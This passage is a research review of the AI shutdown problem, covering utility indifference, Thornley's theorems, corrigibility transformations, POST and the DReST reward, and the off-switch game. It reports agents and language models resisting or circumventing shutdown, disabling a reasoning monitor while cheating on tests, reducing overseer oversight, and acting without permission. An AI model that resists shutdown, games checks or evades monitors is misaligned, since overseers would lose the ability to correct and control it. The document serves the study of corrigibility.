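Carey showed that a trivial change in the surroundings can have the same effect. In this pair of games, the agent's reward function has a 10% chance of being faulty. The agent always obeys a shutdown instruction, but people can give one only in a particular state, which the agent can avoid. Carey sets the reward for shutting down equal to the reward the agent would expect if it reached that state and carried on.

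The two games differ only in whether the detour lowers or raises the agent's reward by a negligible amount. If it lowers the reward, a faulty agent goes to the state where people can stop it, and they do. They can secure an average reward of 0.9 by giving the right instructions. If it raises the reward, perhaps because the agent can reuse the parts of the shutdown button, the agent always takes the detour. In 5% of cases this leads to a loss of 50, which lowers the average by 2.5, and no strategy available to the people can make the average positive.

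The full compensation of Soares and colleagues would not prevent this reversal. Their agent ranks actions by v_N, and dismantling the button for parts raises v_N slightly. Full compensation makes the agent indifferent to whether the button is pressed, but the agent still has an incentive to disable the button if doing so gains it something else, such as the parts.

Carey also considered giving the agent, on shutdown, the reward it would have received by avoiding the button. If the two rewards are exactly equal, the agent is indifferent and its choice is often undefined. The designers could add a rule that it defers to people whenever it is indifferent. But it would be indifferent between shutting down and its best alternative wherever shutdown is possible, so it would have to wait for instructions in all those situations. There would then be little point in building an autonomous agent.

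### Thornley's theorem

Agents without a compensating term can have the same trouble. Thornley proved a theorem, with six conditions, about any agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, where these choices affect only the chance of a press.

- How the agent ranks two prospects does not depend on what else is available.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It does not care whether it has tried to manipulate the button, if everything else is the same.
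- Moving probability between prospects that it ranks equally makes no difference to it.
- Its preferences are transitive: if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of the better of two prospects.

An agent that meets these conditions will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome without one, and will reliably try to cause a press if it prefers the outcome with one. The third and fourth conditions make the three actions equivalent except for their odds, and the last condition makes the agent choose the action with the best odds. The proof doesn't depend on the size of the preference, so even the slightest preference is enough.

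Another theorem shows how rarely such an agent has no preference. This one also assumes completeness, which means that for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or ranks them exactly equal. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short or a long life, which gives 36 pairs of one short and one long life. If the agent always prefers more discoveries within lives of the same length, it can be indifferent between each short life and at most one long life, so at most 6 of the 36 pairs can be ties. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to interfere with the button. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) calls the indifference we want "a knife edge" and concludes that we will rarely get it, because ties are so rare and fragile.

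Having to sacrifice something to manipulate shutdown might still deter the agent, but a third theorem shows that this deterrent weakens as the agent becomes more patient. Suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, which is a modest amount of patience for a useful agent. It will then give up all 50 to avoid a shutdown that would prevent it from discovering the 101. More patient agents will sacrifice more, so the patience that makes an agent useful also reduces the safety margin.

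The theorems don't apply to Armstrong's compensating term, because the compensation changes with the available options and so violates the first condition. But the term has the failures that Soares and colleagues found. Thornley's own proposal drops completeness instead, by training an agent to have no preference between earlier and later shutdown.

### Thorstad's reply

Thorstad accepts most of Thornley's conditions for the sake of argument but questions the third, that the agent does not care about button manipulation as such. In Thornley's model, nobody has asked the agent to shut down. Thorstad compares this with a dog that has picked up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it, but drops it when told to because the command changes its preference.

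Thorstad therefore adds an earlier stage at which a person may ask the agent to shut down. A request can change the agent's choice in two ways. First, it is evidence that carrying on might be disastrous, and an agent that takes this seriously may come to prefer shutdown even if it doesn't object to manipulating buttons. Second, an agent that cares about people's wishes will distinguish interfering with the button after a request from interfering without one, so the third condition no longer holds. Thorstad argues that the theorem points to a serious danger only if we assume that the agent is badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them, and Thornley has not defended that assumption.

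An agent that treats a shutdown request as evidence can prefer shutdown by a large margin, but the size of the margin depends on what it infers from the request. Suppose the agent expects 10 units from working and 1 from shutting down, and a request makes it suspect that continuing could cause a disaster worth −1,000. If it gives the disaster a 5% chance, continuing has an expected value of −40.5, so shutdown is better by 41.5. At 0.5%, continuing is worth about 5, and the agent still prefers to continue. It prefers shutdown only when the chance is above about 0.9%. Thorstad's model also includes only the agent's choices after the request, so it doesn't cover an agent that acts earlier to keep people from seeing a reason to ask.

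### Does an aversion to manipulation restore a margin?

Suppose the robot loses k units whenever it manipulates the button. Without compensation for shutdown, working is worth 9 units more than being shut down, so manipulating the button to cut the chance of a press from 0.3 to 0.1 gains 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 units before the penalty. If k = 3, leaving the button alone is better by 1.2 units, and the robot's estimate of each action's value can be wrong by nearly 0.6 without changing its choice. Giving up the third condition therefore restores a margin here, which makes the guarantee approximation-robust.

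The aversion outweighs the gain from preventing a press only while the stakes stay low. If the robot finds an opportunity worth 100 units, preventing a press is worth 19.8, far more than the aversion can outweigh. Thornley gives this as a reason not to rely on a trained aversion, which may be strong enough in training but too weak when the agent later meets a much bigger opportunity.

Combining the aversion with utility indifference works better than either does alone. The compensation reduces the robot's stake in a press from the whole value of continuing to the error d, so the aversion only has to outweigh that error. With k = 3, the robot leaves the button alone for any d between −15 and 5. These are large errors for a robot whose work is worth 10, and the limits stay the same if the work becomes worth 100, though d may grow. The aversion also works in Carey's second game as long as the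 gain from the detour is below 3.

All of this assumes that the aversion applies to every kind of manipulation. Thornley thinks developers can't currently be confident of that. If they train an agent not to block a button, it may learn to avoid only blocking. It could still mislead people about whether to press, make threats, get another agent to do the blocking or build a decoy button. For a method the agent hasn't learned to avoid, k is zero, and the agent's choice again depends on the sign of a small error or gain. So an aversion that covers 99% of methods doesn't guarantee safety against an agent that searches for the remaining 1%. Soares and colleagues similarly object that a penalty gives the agent a motive to look for methods that don't fit the designers' definition. Accurate compensation weakens this motive, since using a loophole to change the chance of a press is worth at most d.

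Experiments suggest that the strength of the aversion varies widely in language models. Thorstad discusses a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Instructing the models to comply cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. Thorstad argues from these results for clear requests with clear reasons, and notes that no run involved a catastrophe. The results are discouraging for a margin argument, because k seems to depend on the wording of a prompt.

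### Learning that ignores interruptions

In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong shifted attention from the agent's utility function to its learning algorithm. *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes their aim as an agent that does not learn to prevent or seek interruptions. They proved that some algorithms already have this property and that others need a small change to gain it.

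The algorithms differ in how they estimate the value of an action. Suppose the robot's direct route passes a checkpoint where staff stop it half the time. Finishing the direct route is worth 10, being stopped is worth 0, and taking a detour around the checkpoint is worth 8.

- Q-learning values an action by assuming that the best available action will follow. It values the direct route at 10, no matter how often staff stop the robot, so the robot takes the direct route.
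- Sarsa values an action by what actually happens next, including the forced stops. It values the direct route at 5, so the robot learns to take the detour. Orseau and Armstrong's modified version learns from the action that the robot would have chosen without the interruption.

Policy-gradient methods, which developers commonly use to train language models, also learn from what actually happened, so they don't get the property automatically.

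The guarantee is asymptotic. An interrupted agent's behaviour approaches the best behaviour for a world without interruptions, provided it keeps trying every action in every situation forever, so designers can't interrupt it every time from the start. The theorem doesn't limit how often a robot avoids the checkpoint after a million steps. A margin can help. The detour is worth 2 less than the direct route, so the robot chooses correctly once both its estimates are within 1 of the values that Q-learning approaches. If the two routes were worth the same, any leftover error would decide between them. A detour that saved a little time would be worth more than the direct route, as in Carey's second game. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) adds that the approach works only if the agent's model of the world leaves out the agent itself and the shutdown signals.

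### Hudson's corrigibility transformation

Hudson's method replaces indifference with a strict preference. It changes the agent's goal in three steps.

1. Every action comes in two versions, one that accepts any update to the agent's goal (including shutdown) and one that rejects it. Rejecting is free, so the agent has no reason to take costly measures against updates.

2. The agent becomes myopic, meaning that it cares only about its immediate reward. The reward for an action is its predicted long-run value under the original goal, calculated as if the agent rejected all updates, whichever version it chooses.

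3. Choosing the accepting version earns a bonus δ, which can be any amount above zero.

In one of Hudson's experiments, an agent on a grid earns 32 units for reaching a target, with a discount factor of 0.95 and δ equal to 8. The agent can go straight to the target and risk a shutdown request on the way, or first push a button that disables such requests. Suppose the direct path takes 10 steps and the detour takes 12.

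| Action | Predicted value if rejecting updates | Reward if it rejects | Reward if it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the target | 19.2 | 19.2 | 27.2 |
| Push the button first | 17.3 | 17.3 | 25.3 |

Accepting is always better by exactly 8, even when the prediction is wrong, because both versions of an action use the same prediction. The agent also earns the bonus whether or not a request comes, so a large δ gives it no reason to provoke one. A large reward for actually shutting down would give it a reason to do so.

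The bonus does not affect the choice between the two paths, where the margin is only the 1.9 units of reward that the agent loses by taking the detour. If the agent's average reward is within 0.08 of the best possible, the margin bound limits rejection to 1% of choices but button-pushing only to about 4%. If the button lay directly on the path, the second margin would be zero. Hudson warns in a footnote that the transformation does not strictly discourage the agent from preventing updates when doing so loses no reward, so designers should make disrupting the update channel reduce reward at least slightly. The bonus therefore removes the knife edge from the decision to accept an update, but one remains wherever the agent can stop an update from being sent without losing reward.

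The result also depends on myopia. Suppose the next reward would be about 27, and the direct path carries a 90% chance of shutdown before the agent receives it. If the agent gives that reward a weight w, avoiding shutdown is worth about 24w to it. This exceeds the 1.9 units of reward it loses by taking the detour once w is above 0.08. A larger bonus would strengthen the incentive to avoid shutdown, because the agent would lose future bonuses too. Hudson considers myopia a reasonable default for a trained network but does not claim to be certain of it.

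In the grid experiment, Hudson trained each of five kinds of agent 64 times. With the transformation, agents accepted a shutdown in 89% and 92% of runs in the two test environments where requests could occur, which is close to the maximum because requests came only 90% of the time. The other four kinds all stayed below 10%, including one that earned 128 units for shutting down. Agents that could not reject requests usually pushed the button instead, in 62.5% and 80% of runs. The transformed agents pushed it in 2 of 64 runs in one environment and never in the other. In a second experiment, where agents collected fruit worth 1 unit each and δ was 2, transformed agents accepted between 95% and 98% of updates, while ordinary agents rejected about 95%.

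Hudson also tested three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo, on coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. A monitor read their reasoning and would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat, but the models could disable the monitor. When the prompt told them to pass the tests without getting caught, they disabled it 73% of the time on average. When the prompt described the transformed goal, the rate fell to 1%, while cheating stayed at about 90%. But that prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor "but without actually disabling the monitor", so the drop may show only that they follow instructions. Hudson did not train a language model on the transformed reward, which would better test whether the bonus produces a stable preference.

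## Replacing indifference with incomplete preferences

Thornley's shutdown theorems apply to agents that, for any two prospects, either prefer one or rank them exactly equal. Thornley therefore proposes training an agent that has no preference between an earlier shutdown and a later one but doesn't rank them equal either. A small change in payoff would turn exact indifference into a preference, but this agent would still have no preference.

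### Two ways to lack a preference

Suppose each of the delivery robot's shifts ends in shutdown, and it has no preference between delivering 5 parcels in a short shift and 8 in a long one. Then a ninth parcel becomes available in the long shift. The robot prefers delivering 9 parcels in a long shift to delivering 8, but it still has no preference between the long shift and the short one. Decision theorists call this a preferential gap, and they call preferences with such gaps incomplete. If the robot had been indifferent between the two shifts, the ninth parcel would have made it prefer the long one.

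No single utility function U can describe the robot with the gap. U would have to assign equal utility to any two options between which the robot has no preference, so U(short, 5) would have to equal both U(long, 8) and U(long, 9). But the robot prefers a long shift with 9 parcels to a long shift with 8. Describing the robot requires one utility function for short shifts and another for long ones, with no exchange rate between them.

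The gap survives small errors because the robot has no exchange rate between long and short shifts. If it misjudges the long shift by a parcel or two, it still prefers neither.

### POST and the behavioural definition

A trajectory is everything that happens up to shutdown, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. Under Thornley's condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), the agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between any two of different lengths.

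"Preference" here describes only behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and it lacks a preference if it would choose at random, sometimes taking X and sometimes Y. The odds needn't be even. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, count a person who picks X 60% of the time as having no preference. Indifferent agents and agents with a preferential gap both choose at random, so developers have to improve one option slightly to tell them apart. An indifferent agent will then always take the improved option, while an agent with a gap will keep choosing at random.

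Taken literally, the definition implies that language models have no preferences, even between good work and bad, because every answer has a nonzero probability. Experimenters therefore have to measure how random the models' choices are.

### From POST to Neutrality+

In the real world, each action an agent can choose could lead to many trajectories. Thornley calls these trajectories, with their probabilities, a lottery. Two lotteries are "same-length" if they give nonzero probability to exactly the same trajectory lengths, even if one makes early shutdown 99% likely and the other 1%. Thornley argues that a competent agent only ever chooses between same-length lotteries. If it gave some length zero probability, no evidence could raise that probability, and it would accept a bet against that length on any terms.

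An agent that picks trajectory lengths at random need not resist shutdown at random, because resisting and allowing shutdown are same-length lotteries, and POST permits preferences between those. Thornley derives a preference for allowing shutdown in three steps.

1. The agent has no preference between lotteries that are not same-length. If two lotteries share no lengths, this follows from the assumption that an agent never prefers one lottery without preferring some possible outcome of it to some possible outcome of the other. For lotteries that share only some lengths, Thornley arranges six lotteries in a ring. Each beats the next in two of three equally likely cases and differs from it in length in the third. An agent that preferred the better lottery every time would prefer in a circle.

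2. An agent that has no preference between several outcomes won't pay to make one of them likelier. Someone who has no preference among the five flavours on an ice-cream shop's prize wheel won't slip the seller a dollar to bias the spin. Applied to lengths, this gives Neutrality: if one same-length lottery is better at some length and at least as good at every other, the agent always chooses it, whatever the probabilities of the lengths.

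3. Neutrality is silent when one lottery is better at one length and worse at another. With some further assumptions, Thornley extends it to Neutrality+, under which the agent works out its expected utility at each length, adds these up and chooses the lottery with the highest sum.

The probabilities of the different lengths do not appear in that sum. In Thornley's main example, an agent that cares only about making paperclips can use the resources for one paperclip to resist shutdown.

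| Action | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if early | Paperclips if later | Expected paperclips | Neutrality+ sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 | 4 |
| Resist | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 | 2 |

An ordinary maximizer resists, because 1.8 is more than 1.2. An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ allows shutdown, because resisting gets it one fewer paperclip at either length. It acts as if it could not affect the time of shutdown, although it may know that it can.

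Such an agent can still invest. Suppose it can earn its user $1 now or $3 at the next step. The first option totals $1 at both lengths, and the second totals $0 at the shorter length and $3 at the longer. Summed across the two lengths, the options give $2 and $3, so the agent invests.

The argument works only if resisting shutdown leaves the agent worse off at one or more trajectory lengths and better off at none. Thornley thinks this is nearly always true, since resisting takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used for its goals. Even a weak and patchy aversion to resisting helps, because here it only has to make resistance slightly worse at each length.

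### How much exactness remains

The proofs treat all these conditions as exact, but trained agents will meet them only roughly. Thornley and colleagues argue that rough compliance is enough. Suppose an agent picks the longer trajectory 70% of the time when it can choose freely, but spends resources to make that trajectory more likely when shutdown is uncertain. They compare it to a person who makes a choice by flipping a biased coin and then pays to bias the coin further. The person could have picked the favoured option directly, so the payment is wasted, and training for competence should remove such behaviour.

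The comparison assumes that the random choice reflects a real lack of preference, but a noisy maximizer behaves the same way in the free choice. Suppose an agent values a later shutdown 0.85 units more than an earlier one, and chooses an option worth x units more than the alternative with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)). In a free choice it picks the later shutdown 70% of the time, so by the behavioural definition it has no preference. Now suppose it can give up 0.1 units to make the later shutdown 80 percentage points likelier. Doing so is worth 0.8 × 0.85 − 0.1 = 0.58 units to the agent, so it does this 64% of the time. POST as measured by free choices can therefore hold while Neutrality fails.

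The more resisting shutdown lowers the sum, the more error Neutrality+ can tolerate. Suppose a trained agent follows Neutrality+ except that it values a later shutdown for its own sake by d units. In the paperclip example, resisting gains it 0.8d and lowers the sum by 2, so it allows shutdown as long as d is below 2.5. If resisting lowered the sum by only 0.01, d would have to stay below 0.0125. Neutrality+ is therefore approximation-robust against this error if every way of resisting lowers the sum by at least some fixed positive amount, and knife-edge if the drop can be arbitrarily small. Designers can increase the drop only for the methods of resisting they know about.

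Neutrality also requires a sudden jump in behaviour. When resistance is free, the agent may choose at random, but at any cost above zero it must never resist. A neural network's choice probabilities normally change smoothly as its inputs change. If the network resists half the time when resistance is free, it will resist nearly half the time when the cost is a millionth of a unit.

Errors in the world model matter too, because the sum ignores how likely each length is. If only one trajectory in a thousand has a certain length, an agent trained on 100,000 trajectories has seen about 100 examples of it, yet its estimate for that length can count as much as one based on 90,000 examples. Designers can give a length less weight, but the weights are fixed in advance and do not depend on the real probabilities. In the paperclip example, the agent resists if it overestimates the later payoff from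 resisting by more than 2.

An agent might also have good reason to expect more paperclips if it survives after resisting shutdown, because surviving would be evidence of its own power. In Thornley's example, the agent would then expect 10 paperclips instead of 2, which raises the sum for resisting to 10, well above the 4 for allowing shutdown. Thornley replies that surviving after hardly resisting would be even stronger evidence of power. The agent would therefore resist very little, which raises its chance of surviving the first step only from 10% to 10.01% in Thornley's numbers.

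Neutrality+ brings back exact indifference in one place. Thornley would set how much a dollar in a short trajectory counts relative to a dollar in a long one by training the agent to be indifferent between particular pairs of lotteries. An error in this weight affects usefulness more than safety, because Neutrality compares lotteries length by length and doesn't depend on the weight. Usefulness also tolerates some error. In the investment example, the agent invests as long as it values a dollar in the short trajectory less than twice as much as a dollar in the long one.

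### The DReST reward

Developers need a reward that makes an agent choose lengths at random while doing its best at whichever length it picks. Thornley and colleagues designed one called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent goes through the same environment many times, in a series of mini-episodes, and can't remember earlier ones. In mini-episode i, a coin of value c earns it

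λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where

- λ is a constant between 0 and 1,
- a is the number of earlier mini-episodes in which it chose the same length,
- k is the number of available lengths, and
- m is the most it could collect at that length.

Dividing by m gives the best short trajectory and the best long one the same reward before the discount. The first factor shrinks each time the agent repeats a length. The rewards below assume λ = 0.9, two trajectory lengths and an agent that always collects everything it can.

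| Mini-episode | Always long | Long and short in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.949 | 1.054 |
| 3 | 0.900 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 0.854 | 1.054 |
| Total | 3.70 | 4.11 |

Alternating between lengths would be best, but the agent can't tell which mini-episode it is in, so its best policy is to choose each length with probability 0.5, which earns 4.01 on average. Thornley and colleagues prove that, in any series of more than one mini-episode, every policy with the highest expected total gives all lengths equal probability and collects as much as possible at each length.

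The reward is rather flat near the optimum. Over 32 mini-episodes, always choosing the long trajectory earns 15.9 and an even split earns 32.7, but a 60/40 split earns 32.2. Training therefore exerts little pressure against a mild bias.

In a complex task nobody will know m exactly. Thornley and colleagues tested how much this matters by leaving out the division. They set the coin's value to 1 at one length and varied its value at the other. They measured randomness with an entropy-based neutrality score, which is 1 for an even split between two lengths and 0 for an agent that always picks the same one. With λ = 0.9 the score stayed above 0.5 for every value from 0.1 to 10, so a rough estimate of m is enough to keep the choice random, though even an 89/11 split scores about 0.5. Lowering λ makes the method tolerate larger errors in m.

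### What trained agents do

The first experiments trained a separate agent for each of several small gridworlds, boards of squares where an agent moves to collect coins. In the main gridworld, shutdown came after 4 steps unless the agent stepped on a button that added 4 more. The usefulness score measured how many coins the agent collected as a share of those available at its chosen length. After 131,072 mini-episodes, agents trained with DReST scored 0.995 on neutrality and 0.900 on usefulness. Agents trained with an ordinary reward scored 0.199 and 0.936.

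Cullen, Garland and colleagues (*Towards Shutdownable Agents*, 2026) tested whether the behaviour carries over to new situations. They trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds for 100 million steps, using two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 new gridworlds. With DReST, neutrality was 0.75 for PPO and 0.77 for A2C, compared with zero for the ordinary reward. Usefulness was 0.74 for both algorithms with DReST, compared with 0.67 for PPO and 0.64 for A2C with the ordinary reward. The agents trained with the ordinary reward did better on the training gridworlds, and Cullen and colleagues suspect that acting randomly kept the DReST agents from memorizing them.

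The April 2026 version of the paper also includes results for a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B. On 100 prompts, the model could raise its expected reward by influencing a human overseer and so reducing oversight, though this lowered its reward at each length. Models trained with an ordinary reward did this 91% of the time and those trained with DReST did it 47% of the time, whereas Neutrality requires that they never do it.

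The newest version, from October 2026, replaces these results, because the order of the answer options had partly caused some of them. The new experiments used four larger models, randomized the order and let the models reason before answering. The models trained on 2,048 prompts in which they chose when they would shut down and how well they would do a task. On 500 prompts about unfamiliar kinds of task, DReST models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 on neutrality and at least 0.99 on usefulness. Models trained with an ordinary reward scored below 0.06 on neutrality.

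A separate test used 500 prompts in which models could accept lower scores to influence when they were shut down. In one prompt, a model must summarize a legal case. It has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, with a score of 3, and a 35% chance of a later one, with a score of 9. It can write a script that cuts the chance of early shutdown to 25%, but doing so takes time and lowers the scores to 1 and 7. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral agent would decline to write it because the score is lower whether shutdown comes early or late. A follow-up used 300 prompts in which the expected score rose by no more than 0.6. The table gives the share of answers in which the model accepted lower scores to influence shutdown.

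| Model | Ordinary reward | DReST | Ordinary reward, small gain | DReST, small gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

DReST lowered every rate, by 5 to 20 percentage points in the main test and 17 to 27 in the follow-up. Added randomness can't fully explain this, because noise alone would move a rate towards 50%, and two of the rates fell below 50%. The models also continued to choose sensibly in other cases, taking the action at least 95% of the time when it improved the work and at most 8% of the time when it also lowered the expected score.

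These results count against the biased-coin argument, at least for models of this size. All four models chose lengths quite randomly, yet still gave something up to influence shutdown in most cases in the main test. gpt-oss-20b, whose choices were the most random, did this more often than Granite, whose choices were the least random. The DReST models also did it less often when the gain was small. The size of the gain would make no difference to a neutral agent, so the expected score still seems to affect the models' choices. In these tests the models only picked from written options, and none faced a real shutdown.

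### The cost in performance

Thorstad objects that POST makes agents much less useful. In one gridworld, pressing a button extends the game from two steps to five and brings another coin within reach. A fully neutral agent presses it only half the time, and would do the same if the extension brought a thousand coins, so there is no limit to how many coins it can miss. Thorstad compares the agent to a tax dodger who reasons that he is better off not paying whether or not he is jailed, but forgets that paying makes jail less likely. The usefulness scores are not evidence against this objection, because they count only the coins available at the length the agent chose. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

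Thornley's paper gives a partial answer. A deployed agent faces lotteries, so it doesn't choose at random whether to carry on. It can also protect itself from accidents, because trajectory length is the number of steps until a shutdown signal, and a robot hit by a car has not received one. In Thornley's example, crossing a busy road at once gives the robot a 50% chance of 4 units and a 50% chance of nothing, while waiting gives it 3 for certain. Shutdown comes at step 5 either way, so the robot waits.

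But the agent is reckless about anything that might get it shut down. Thornley describes an agent that can earn its user $1 honestly or steal $2, and will earn another $100 if it is still running afterwards. The chance of early shutdown is 1% if it works honestly and 99% if it steals. Honest work has an expected total of $100 and theft only $3, yet the agent steals, because theft yields a dollar more whether or not it is shut down early. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to care about theft. This works for mistakes that people notice and can undo, but not for reckless acts that do permanent damage.

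### Money pumps and commitments

Incomplete preferences can also seem to make an agent exploitable. If the robot has 9 parcels in a long shift and is offered a swap for the short shift with 5, then another for a long shift with 8, it may accept both because it has no preference in either swap. It would then be worse off than when it began. Decision theorists call such a sequence a money pump, and they worry that a capable agent would complete its preferences to avoid it.

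One reply is resolute choice, which means sticking to a plan made in advance. A robot that never accepts anything worse than an option it has already given up will refuse the second swap, and its preferences can stay incomplete. Another reply, from Thornley's argument, is that Neutrality+ ranks all same-length lotteries. An agent that faces only those lotteries therefore has complete preferences over its real options, and this particular pump never arises.

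Another weakness is that the agent's preferences can change predictably when news arrives. Suppose it will have $2 after two steps and then sees a coin toss. It gets another $3 only if the coin lands tails and it keeps running, but on tails it will probably shut down first. Building a robot beforehand to resist shutdown on tails raises its expected total in the longer trajectory from $2.50 to $3.33 and leaves the total in the shorter one at $2, so the agent builds the robot if doing so is free. Soares and colleagues found that indifferent agents manage the news in the same way.

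Thornley points out that the agent gains only by committing itself before the toss. Afterwards, the agent would not pay to resist, whichever way the coin had landed. A high enough price also deters it, and in this example it builds the robot only if the robot costs less than about 42 cents. The reply to the money pump makes the problem worse, though, because an agent that can stick to its plans can also commit itself to resisting.

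### Successor agents

An agent that satisfies POST may build other agents because they help with its task, and POST doesn't require those agents to accept shutdown. Thornley replies that the easiest way to make a capable new agent is to copy oneself, and exact copies would be neutral too. Making a capable agent that isn't neutral would probably require a separate training process. The first agent would then have to find a way to make the new one do what it wants, and people could watch for such attempts.

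That reply is weaker where other capable models are already available. An agent that can hand part of its task to another company's model doesn't need to copy itself or train anything, and it would have no reason to check whether that model accepts shutdown.

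## Deference that rests on uncertainty about human preferences

Utility indifference and POST both give the agent a special attitude to shutdown. Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, proposes a machine that has no such attitude. Its only objective is to satisfy human preferences, but it starts out uncertain what those are and learns about them from human behaviour. This gives the machine a reason to let people stop it, because someone reaching for the off switch probably knows something about those preferences that the machine doesn't. Thorstad's argument that a shutdown request is evidence relies on the same mechanism.

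### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced this idea to a game between a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human, U, it doesn't know exactly. The human knows U but can't simply write it down for the robot. The robot shares the human's payoff and has three possible moves:

- It can act at once, which is worth U.
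- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either allows the action, which is worth U, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

In an example of Russell's, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice approves in 60% of cases, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

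The robot's incentive to wait, Δ, is the value of waiting minus the value of the better of the other two moves. For Rob it is 18 − 10 = 8. In general,

Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0),

where E is the average over the robot's beliefs and π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U. When the action looks good on average, Δ is the margin between waiting and acting without permission.

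Δ is never negative when the human is rational. A rational human allows the action when U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise, so waiting always yields the larger of U and 0. Acting yields U and switching off yields 0, so neither can do better than waiting on average. Waiting beats acting by the expected harm it prevents and beats switching off by the expected benefit it keeps, so Δ is strictly positive when the robot thinks U could be either negative or positive.

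The argument works only if the human's choice depends on U. If lightning switched the robot off at random, waiting would be worth a weighted average of U and 0, which is never more than the larger of the two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare that case to the indifference that Soares and colleagues found.

### How learning shrinks the margin

For an action that looks good on average, Δ equals the expected harm from acting without permission, so it falls as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good. The table assumes that the robot's belief about U is Gaussian (a bell curve) with a mean of 1.

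| Standard deviation of the belief, σ | Chance that the action is harmful | Δ with a rational human | Human error rate at which Δ reaches zero | Human noise β at which Δ reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | 7.1% | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.0042 | 0.42% | 0.125 |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.0000018 | 0.00018% | 0.031 |

Halving σ from 1 to 0.5 divides the margin by about 20, and halving it again to 0.25 divides the remaining margin by about 2,400. A robot with σ = 0.25 might therefore act without asking because it misjudged the value of waiting by two millionths of a unit.

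In the limit, the robot is certain that U is 1. A rational human would always approve, so waiting and acting are both worth 1 and Δ is zero. If the human wrongly refuses with any probability ε above zero, waiting is worth only 1 − ε, so the robot acts without waiting. The guarantee at certainty is therefore knife-edge in the human's error rate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is optimal for a robot with no uncertainty only if the human is perfectly rational.

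Designers could keep Δ large by making the robot less certain than its evidence justifies, but the robot would then be less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when it had the correct amount of uncertainty. Exaggerating the uncertainty reduced this value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### People who make mistakes

A robot that is still uncertain can tolerate some human error. Suppose the human gives the wrong answer with probability ε, however much is at stake. Let B be the expected benefit of the action (its chance of being good times its average value when good), and let H be the expected harm. Acting is worth B − H and waiting is worth (1 − ε)B − εH, so waiting is better as long as

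ε < H/(B + H).

This formula gives the error rates in the table. At σ = 0.25, the robot stops deferring if it expects more than about one mistake in 560,000 answers.

Neth (2025) makes the same point in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* with a more confident Rob, who thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice. Here B is 40.5 and H is 0.5, so Rob books without asking once the error rate exceeds about 1.2%. Errors can occur because Rob mishears Alice, or because Alice lies or deceives herself about what she wants. At an error rate of 2%, a refusal would still leave a 16% chance that she would like the hotel, and booking would be worth about 2.8 on average. Rob would therefore lose nothing by listening to her answer, but he would book whatever she said.

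Neth notes that for any error rate above zero, some robot is confident enough not to defer. So the guarantee tolerates some error if we fix how uncertain the robot is, but a guarantee that covers every possible belief is knife-edge.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the analysis to beliefs and human errors of any form. The robot needs only five numbers: the chance that the action is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and the chance that the human decides correctly in each of those cases. It prefers acting to asking when

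B × (chance that the human refuses a good action) > H × (chance that the human refuses a bad action).

The theorem and corollary contain misprints, but this condition follows from the proof. Wrong refusals matter far more than wrong approvals for the confident Rob. If Alice refuses 1.3% of good bookings, Rob stops asking, even if she catches every bad one.

People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means a noisier human. With β = 0.5, the human wrongly stops an action worth 1 about 12% of the time, but an action worth 3 only 0.25% of the time. For a Gaussian belief with mean μ, Δ changes sign at exactly

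β = σ²/(2|μ|).

Suppose μ is positive, and compare an action worth u with one worth −u. The robot considers the good action e^(2μu/σ²) times as likely as the bad one, and the human is e^(u/β) times as likely to stop the bad action as the good one. Stopping the bad action gains u and stopping the good one loses u, so waiting is better when e^(u/β) is larger than e^(2μu/σ²), which means β is below σ²/(2μ).

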